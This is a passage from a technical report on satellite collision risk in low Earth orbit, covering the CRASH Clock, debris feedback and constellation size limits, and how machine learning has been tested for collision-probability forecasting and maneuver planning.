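| January 1, 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 1, 2021 | 62 days | 1.6% |
| January 1, 2023 | 11 days | 9% |
| June 25, 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| January 26, 2026 | 3.8 days | 23% |
| May 4, 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The chance during an outage of one hour has more than doubled since June 2025, to about 1.7%.

These values depend heavily on what counts as a dangerous approach. The researchers count any pass within 10 m between two satellites, because a Starlink V2 Mini is about 29 m long and could be tumbling. Using 4.8 m instead, based on average satellite areas, and reducing the distance for debris to match raises the Clock for June 2025 from 5.5 to 23 days. The first version of the paper gave 2.8 days for that date, the figure reported in Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely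 Orbital Collision*. The researchers revised that figure after feedback from other specialists. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026) uses a modified Clock with different assumptions about encounters, so its values are not directly comparable.

Another objection is that satellites in a constellation do not move at random. Their operators space them to miss one another, and this spacing would take time to break down. Thiele and colleagues reply that their simulations started from the satellites' actual orbits and agreed with the gas formula to within a factor of two. Those simulations left out atmospheric drag, which would disturb the spacing sooner.

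Aaron Rosengren, an engineer who was not involved, told Scientific American in *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* that the trend matters more than the exact number. The 17% is the chance that any two cataloged objects, anywhere in low Earth orbit, will have such an approach. The article mistakenly describes it as the risk to an average satellite.

The Clock measures how much operators depend on avoidance, but not how well avoidance works. If SpaceX made its software ten times more reliable, the Clock would not change. Lawler, who helped design the Clock, points out in *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions* (2026) that no two satellites have collided since 2009, although nearly 20 times as many are now in orbit. Lawler credits careful constellation design, maneuvers and some luck.

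The Clock also does not measure the probability that all satellites will lose control together. Lawler lists an exceptional solar storm, a cyberattack and a bad software update as possible causes. Large automated fleets are particularly vulnerable to the last two, because one fault can disable every satellite running the same software at once, even if each makes its own decisions.

### When avoidance cannot keep up

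Avoidance could also fail gradually, if debris accumulates faster than operators can track and dodge it. Gopalan and Honnappa note that most models of debris growth assume a fixed success rate for avoidance. In theirs, each satellite can handle only so many conjunctions at a time, so the chance of failing to avoid a potential collision rises with the number of fragments, q:

α(q) = α₀ + (1 − α₀) · q/(q + Q_sat)

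(This α has nothing to do with the three in the traffic model.) The baseline α₀ is the chance of failure when there is almost no debris. Q_sat measures capacity, roughly the number of conjunctions a satellite could process in the average warning time. With α₀ = 0.05, Q_sat = 10 and q = 10, in the model's own units,

α(10) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 10/20 = 0.525

so avoidance fails more than half the time. At q = 1 it fails about 14% of the time. Each satellite also meets ten times as many fragments at q = 10, so its risk of destruction is about 38 times as high.

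This feedback can produce two stable states at the same launch rate. To see why, consider how many new fragments each existing one causes, on average, before it falls out of orbit. If the number is below one, debris declines, and if it is above one, debris grows. In Gopalan and Honnappa's example, a launch rate of 2 gives these values once the number of satellites has adjusted to the debris:

| Fragments q | Chance that avoidance fails | New fragments per fragment | Debris then |
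|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.84 | declines |
| 5 | 37% | 1.08 | grows |
| 10 | 53% | 0.93 | declines |

The shell clears itself if debris starts below about q = 2.6. Otherwise debris builds up to about 8.2 and stays there, because by then only half as many working satellites are left to be hit. A single bad collision could therefore move the shell from the clean state to the dirty one even if the launch rate doesn't change. Operators would then have to cut the launch rate below about 1.85 to clean it up.

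Better avoidance raises the launch rate at which the clean state disappears, called the tipping point. It raises the rate needed for recovery much less:

| Baseline failure α₀ | Tipping point | Recovery below | Cut needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.04 | about 1.74 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 2.51 | about 1.85 | 26% |
| 0.005 | 3.19 | about 1.95 | 39% |

This is not a reason to use less reliable software, because with the most reliable version operators can recover at a launch rate of 1.95, higher than in the other two cases. They have to make a deeper cut only because they start from a higher rate. The danger is that they use the improvement to launch more satellites, and then have to cut launches by much more if the shell passes its tipping point.

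If launches increase slowly past the tipping point, the fragment count stays low for a while and then jumps, so waiting for debris to rise is a poor way to notice the problem. Gopalan and Honnappa would limit launches according to the number of fragments. A limit based on the number of working satellites would backfire, because collisions would reduce that number and so permit more launches. Launching more satellites can also mean that fewer complete their missions. In the example with a baseline of 0.05, 99% of satellites complete their missions near the tipping point of 2.51, but only 17% do at a launch rate of 4, so about a quarter as many missions succeed. However, no agency can impose a launch limit on every country's operators.

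These results depend on several assumptions. The model covers one isolated shell in which satellites always avoid one another and dead satellites, so it leaves out the effects of poor coordination between operators. The launch rates are in arbitrary units and cannot be compared with real ones. Each collision produces an average of eight fragments, whereas *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) assumes 112 that are heavy enough to destroy another satellite. With everything else unchanged, using 112 would lower every tipping point by a factor of 14.

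Saturation matters most. If Q_sat is large enough, the second stable state disappears, but guaranteeing this takes a capacity of 1,520 for a baseline of 0.05 and about 159,000 for a baseline of 0.005, compared with 10 in the example. It is unclear whether real satellites are anywhere near saturation. Starlink's software updates its predictions every ten minutes, and the average satellite dodges less than once a week, so onboard computing is unlikely to be the limit today. Tracking is a more plausible limit, because software cannot avoid debris that nobody has found, and according to Lawler, it typically takes about 100 days to catalog half the debris from a collision.

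### How large a constellation can be

Lewis estimates how many satellites a constellation can hold before its own collisions produce debris faster than the atmosphere removes it. He models each constellation as if nothing else were in its orbit. He assumes that every maneuver succeeds and that maneuvers reduce collisions to 1% of what they would otherwise be. He also assumes that satellites keep avoiding collisions until they reenter, except for the 1% that fail and drift down without control.

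Even so, six of the 16 existing or planned constellations may exceed the size at which debris would keep growing without limit. They are China's Guowang, SpaceX's proposed orbital data centers, and the plans of Starcloud, E-Space, Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) and Cowboy Space (Stampede). Another three would cause debris to grow but eventually level off, and the remaining seven are below the size thresholds for either outcome.

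Altitude can matter more than the number of satellites. SpaceX's planned 15,000 satellites for mobile phones stay within the limit, while Project Sunrise would exceed it with only 300 satellites at 1,800 km, where the air is too thin to remove debris. Some results depend on guesses about satellites that nobody has built. Starcloud exceeds the limit only if its satellites are larger than its first one, and E-Space only if its satellites have no propulsion. "Without limit" describes the model's prediction over infinite time, so it does not imply a sudden disaster.

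The results are more favorable to large fleets than those of an earlier study by Lewis and Kessler, which Lawler cites as evidence that Starlink's main altitude is already past the runaway limit. That study assumed that satellites could not maneuver, and Lewis now thinks this assumption probably made it too pessimistic.

But perfect avoidance is a generous assumption, and small failures add up quickly. If maneuvers succeed a fraction ε of the time, the collision rate of working satellites, compared with no avoidance at all, is

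0.01 · ε + (1 − ε)

This is 1% at ε = 1, 1.99% at ε = 0.99, and 10.9% at ε = 0.9. One failed maneuver in a hundred therefore nearly doubles the collision rate. The limit on the constellation's size falls by a smaller factor than the collision rate rises, because failed satellites cause part of the debris however often maneuvers succeed.

License reviews rarely include a calculation like this. Lewis writes that national regulators usually assess the risk from one satellite at a time and count its chance of hitting a large object as zero while it can maneuver. Under this method, the calculated total of this risk for a fleet of 100,000 maneuverable satellites is also zero.

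## Machine learning: what has been tried and what it was trusted to do

The avoidance systems in the earlier cases, including Starlink's, appear to follow rules that engineers wrote and thresholds that managers chose. With machine learning, software instead improves by adjusting itself as it processes many examples or practices in a simulator. Researchers have tried using it to forecast how a collision warning will develop and to decide when and how a satellite should fire its thrusters. Operators can already buy the forecasts as advice. Using machine learning to plan maneuvers doesn't appear to have gone beyond simulations and prototypes.

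### ESA's competition of 2019

In October 2019 ESA released more than four years of its collision warnings for an open prediction competition. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay et al., 2020) describes the data and the results. The set contained 199,082 CDMs about 15,321 close approaches, with the satellites' names and the dates removed. Teams saw only the CDMs issued at least two days before closest approach, which is about when ESA has to start planning a maneuver. They had to predict the Pc in the last CDM, issued less than a day before closest approach.

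ESA counted an event as high-risk if its final Pc was 10⁻⁶ or more. It chose a value well below the usual maneuver threshold so that there would be more such events to learn from. The score, where lower is better, was

L = MSE / F₂, with F₂ = 5pq / (4p + q)

Here p is the share of alarms that were correct and q is the share of high-risk events that the model caught. F₂ gives more weight to q because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. MSE is the average squared error in the logarithm of Pc over the high-risk events only.

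The obvious forecast, which repeats the latest Pc, scored 0.694, and only 12 of the 96 teams did better. The winner scored 0.556, an improvement of 20%. The winner's typical error on a high-risk event was a factor of about 4, compared with about 5 for the repeated Pc. But the winner was slightly worse at separating high-risk events from the rest, with an F₂ of 0.733 against 0.739.

The winning entry was also not a learned model. The team had tried automated machine learning, which did well on the training data and poorly on the test. It then switched to thresholds set by hand. For instance, if the latest Pc was between about 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁷, the entry predicted 10⁻⁵. The team told ESA that it had found the high-risk events partly by trial and error, using the scores from the competition website.

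Uriot and colleagues later repeated the test on 505 new random divisions of the data. The winner's thresholds now had an F₂ 14% lower than the simple rule's. A standard learned model, built from decision trees, beat the simple rule by a small but real 1.3%.

### Why rare dangers are hard to learn

Only 30 of the 15,321 events ended with a Pc of 10⁻⁴ or more. A model that classified every event as below that threshold would be right 99.8% of the time but would miss all 30. ESA also removed the warnings that came before its own avoidance maneuvers, because a burn changes the outcome in a way that can't be predicted from the earlier data. This removed some of the most dangerous cases.

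None of the events was a collision, so a model trained on them learns to predict a later calculation of collision probability (Pc). If poor tracking diluted the final Pc, the value the model is trained to match is diluted too.

The same shortage affects testing. A test set made from a fifth of the usable events contains about 43 high-risk ones. F₂ varies by about 0.045 depending on which 43 are included, six times the learned model's advantage of 0.008, so Uriot and colleagues had to divide the data into training and test sets hundreds of times to detect that advantage. The competition used only one division, with 150 usable high-risk events in the test set and 66 left for training. Of 5,000 models that the researchers later trained on that division, one beat the simple rule's score on both sets.

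Some events may be unpredictable from the warnings alone. All ten leading teams missed the same 11 high-risk events, in which Pc jumped from very low to very high near the end. The orbit data for these events were unusually uncertain, so better tracking would probably have helped more than a better model.

### Later forecasts

Two follow-ups tried to work around these limits. *Towards Automated Satellite Conjunction Management with Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) trained a neural network on ESA's data to estimate how uncertain its forecasts were. *Spacecraft Collision Risk Assessment with Probabilistic Programming* (2020) proposed generating realistic artificial events to make up for the missing real ones. *Conjunction Data Messages for Space Collision Behave as a Poisson Process* (2023) addressed the narrower problem of predicting when the next CDM would arrive, which helps an operator decide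 whether to wait for it. The paper rejected standard machine learning for this task because it needs too much data.

Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues at TÜBİTAK UZAY, a Turkish space research institute, trained a neural network to predict the Pc in the next CDM (*Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model*, 2026). They used 1,075 real events and described each CDM with 44 numbers, including the miss distance, the uncertainty and recent trends. The test set had 133 events, 16 of them risky by the 10⁻⁶ standard. The model caught 13 of the 16 and raised 5 false alarms.

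Its accuracy of 94% is only six points above the 88% that calling every event safe would have scored. Because there were just 16 risky events, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. Tok and colleagues do not compare the model with simply using the latest Pc as the forecast, so it is unclear whether machine learning improved the forecast.

In one of Tok and colleagues' sample predictions, the model forecast a Pc of 1.95 × 10⁻⁵, but the next CDM gave 1.23 × 10⁻⁴. The prediction was below the usual maneuver threshold of 10⁻⁴ and the CDM's value was above it, so an operator who relied on the model might not have prepared a burn. The researchers regard the error as a slight underestimate within the same level of risk. They propose the model only as an additional aid to analysts, which suits these results.

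### Three ways to plan a maneuver

Someone still has to choose the burn after a forecast. Three recent studies automate that choice, but only *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* uses learning. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator, receives points for good results and adjusts a neural network to score higher. *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints* searches through possible plans before the encounter. Hui, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance*, calculate the positions from which a satellite can still avoid a collision.

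| | Reinforcement learning | Semi-decentralized planning | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned? | Yes | No | No |
| Inputs | Own position, velocity and fuel, and the positions of up to 100 debris objects | The first warning, own burns, and updates shared after ground contacts | The neighbor's relative position and velocity |
| Choices | Thrust in any direction, every second | Wait, or change speed by 0.5 m/s forward or backward, at least every two hours | Thrust in any direction within the orbital plane |
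| Objective | Survive and keep a distance, with a penalty for using fuel | Miss by about 5 km with few burns | Keep a minimum separation whatever the neighbor does |
| Simulated test | 1,000 encounters in geostationary orbit | 52 encounters in low Earth orbit, 200 runs each | Recovery after an escape, in a circular orbit about 500 km up |
| Result | 97.5% avoided | 61% of runs ended with a miss of 4 to 7 km, none with a collision | No success rate |

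**Reinforcement learning.** The learned planner scored 97.5%, compared with 20.7% for a hand-written rule and 27.5% for a planner that calculates a sideways push. However, the test suited the learned planner. If the satellite took no action, it collided after 64 seconds on average, whereas real operators usually have days of warning and can make a small burn early. The software was also given exact positions, so it didn't have to account for covariance.

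The planner's solution was to thrust very hard, which changed the satellite's speed by 888 m/s on average and used 254 kg of fuel. The sample Starlink burn of May 2026 lasted about as long but changed the speed by 0.3 m/s, roughly 3,000 times less. A geostationary satellite typically needs about 50 m/s a year to hold its position, so one such maneuver would use about 18 years' worth. The researchers attribute this to their scoring, which penalized collisions far more than wasted fuel. An operator would have to get that balance right before trusting the planner with a real thruster.

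**Semi-decentralized planning** is for two operators who want to avoid a collision but can exchange news only after both satellites have been in contact with the ground. The planner knows in advance when those contacts will happen and accounts for the coming updates in its instructions to both satellites. Plans with constant contact put 60% of runs in the target range, and the semi-decentralized plans did as well with 28.5% fewer exchanges. With no exchanges after the first warning, 28% of runs ended in the target range. In two encounters that the researchers examined closely, the exchanges around the time of the burns mattered most.

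Even without further contact, no run ended with a miss of less than 1 km. This is probably in part because a single planner had written compatible instructions for both satellites from the same warning, an advantage real operators rarely have. Even runs with constant contact reached the target range only 60% of the time, probably because the burn size was fixed and a change of 0.5 m/s two hours ahead moves a satellite roughly 10 km.

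**Reachability.** Hui and colleagues assume the worst about a neighbor that shares nothing. In effect, they compute

V = max over own thrust, min over the neighbor's thrust, of (closest distance − required separation)

If V is above zero, the satellite can escape no matter what the neighbor does; otherwise, the neighbor can force the two too close together. The satellite follows its normal course until it nears the edge of the unsafe region, then evades and later returns to its place.

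The guarantee depends on the satellite having the stronger thruster. Hui and colleagues assume it can accelerate at 0.1 m/s² and its neighbor at 0.05 m/s². Ignoring orbital motion, the satellite would gain ½ × 0.05 × 100² = 250 m in 100 seconds even if the neighbor chased it. But 0.1 m/s² is about 330 times the acceleration in Starlink's sample burn, and two satellites of the same design would have no advantage over each other. The model also covers only satellites in the same circular orbit, excluding the fast crossing encounters that cause most of the concern in low Earth orbit.

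Another problem is that the published formula has the controlled satellite minimize V, which makes sense when the satellite is returning to its place but not when it is avoiding a neighbor. The plotted results likewise show recovery, not the unsafe region. This may be only an error in the write-up, but if the software does the same, the mathematical guarantee is of little use for avoiding collisions.

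### What operators use

Of the six tasks an operator might delegate, learned systems in service mainly help with assessing risk. The clearest example is Neuraspace, a company with operations in Portugal and Luxembourg. SatNews' *neuraspace intros machine learning prediction plots for earlier collision avoidance planning* (2023) describes a tool that helps operators decide, several days earlier than before, whether to act on the data they have or wait for more. The operator still makes the decision. SatNews (2026) reports that the platform predicts Pc days earlier than traditional methods. The Luxembourg Space Agency says that Neuraspace supports close to 500 satellites. It lists "decision automation" among the uses of the company's models but does not make clear whether any customer lets the software order a burn.

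ESA has sought a larger role for machine learning, covering both risk assessment and the choice of maneuver. Its contractor GMV describes a prototype that would use machine learning to make avoidance decisions on its own and propose the best maneuver. GMV planned to validate it with past warnings. It is unclear how much of the pilot version that Gugeanu presented relies on machine learning. According to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance*, NASA has also explored using machine learning for go/no-go decisions, but mainly to filter warnings and support its analysts.

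No operator is publicly known to let a learned system fire thrusters, decide which party moves, or set the threshold. The survey *Space AI* (2025) finds machine learning most useful for sorting warnings and reducing false urgency. This is most valuable to an operator with dozens or hundreds of satellites and a small team. SpaceX needs it less because its software can respond to every warning above the threshold without using staff time.

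### Adaptability against predictability

Machine learning is attractive mainly because it can pick up patterns nobody has written a rule for. In ESA's data, the better models used the latest Pc, the debris object's uncertainty and even the number of sunspots. A model could also learn that one operator's files usually understate uncertainty. Operators that refuse to share their data might still train a common model by exchanging only the adjustments to it, an approach called federated learning.

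Verifying such a model is much harder than verifying a threshold. SpaceX reported 22 failed avoidances against 207,152 maneuvers, or about one in 9,400. To show with 95% confidence that a learned planner fails no more often, an operator would need about 28,000 realistic test encounters in a row without a failure. A simulator can run that many, but the result depends on how accurately it reproduces real encounters.

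The other operator also needs to know what the satellite is likely to do. In 2021 SpaceX could at least tell OneWeb its threshold for maneuvering and its usual burn time. A neural network's behavior cannot be summarized so briefly, and retraining may change it. Publishing each planned burn would solve much of this problem, but it would not help before the plan is final, nor would it explain after a collision why a satellite held its course.

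Old training data can be misleading too. ESA's warnings date from 2015 to 2019, when Starlink had barely begun, and include no storm as strong as the one in May 2024. The winning team found that its score improved if it rated every encounter with an intact satellite as low-risk. That rule would be dangerous now, because the ten objects Starlink avoids most are all satellites.

*On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026) recommends surrounding learned software with fixed limits, constant monitoring and a cautious fallback, and introducing updates in stages so that operators can reverse them. This approach suits maneuver planning well, because ordinary screening software can check any proposed path, however the planner found it, and reject it if Pc is too high. The same check cannot catch a learned filter that wrongly dismisses a warning, because there is no proposed path to examine. Tok and colleagues'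 model missed three of 16 risky events in this way. An operator can reduce this risk by letting a model move warnings up an analyst's list but never remove them.
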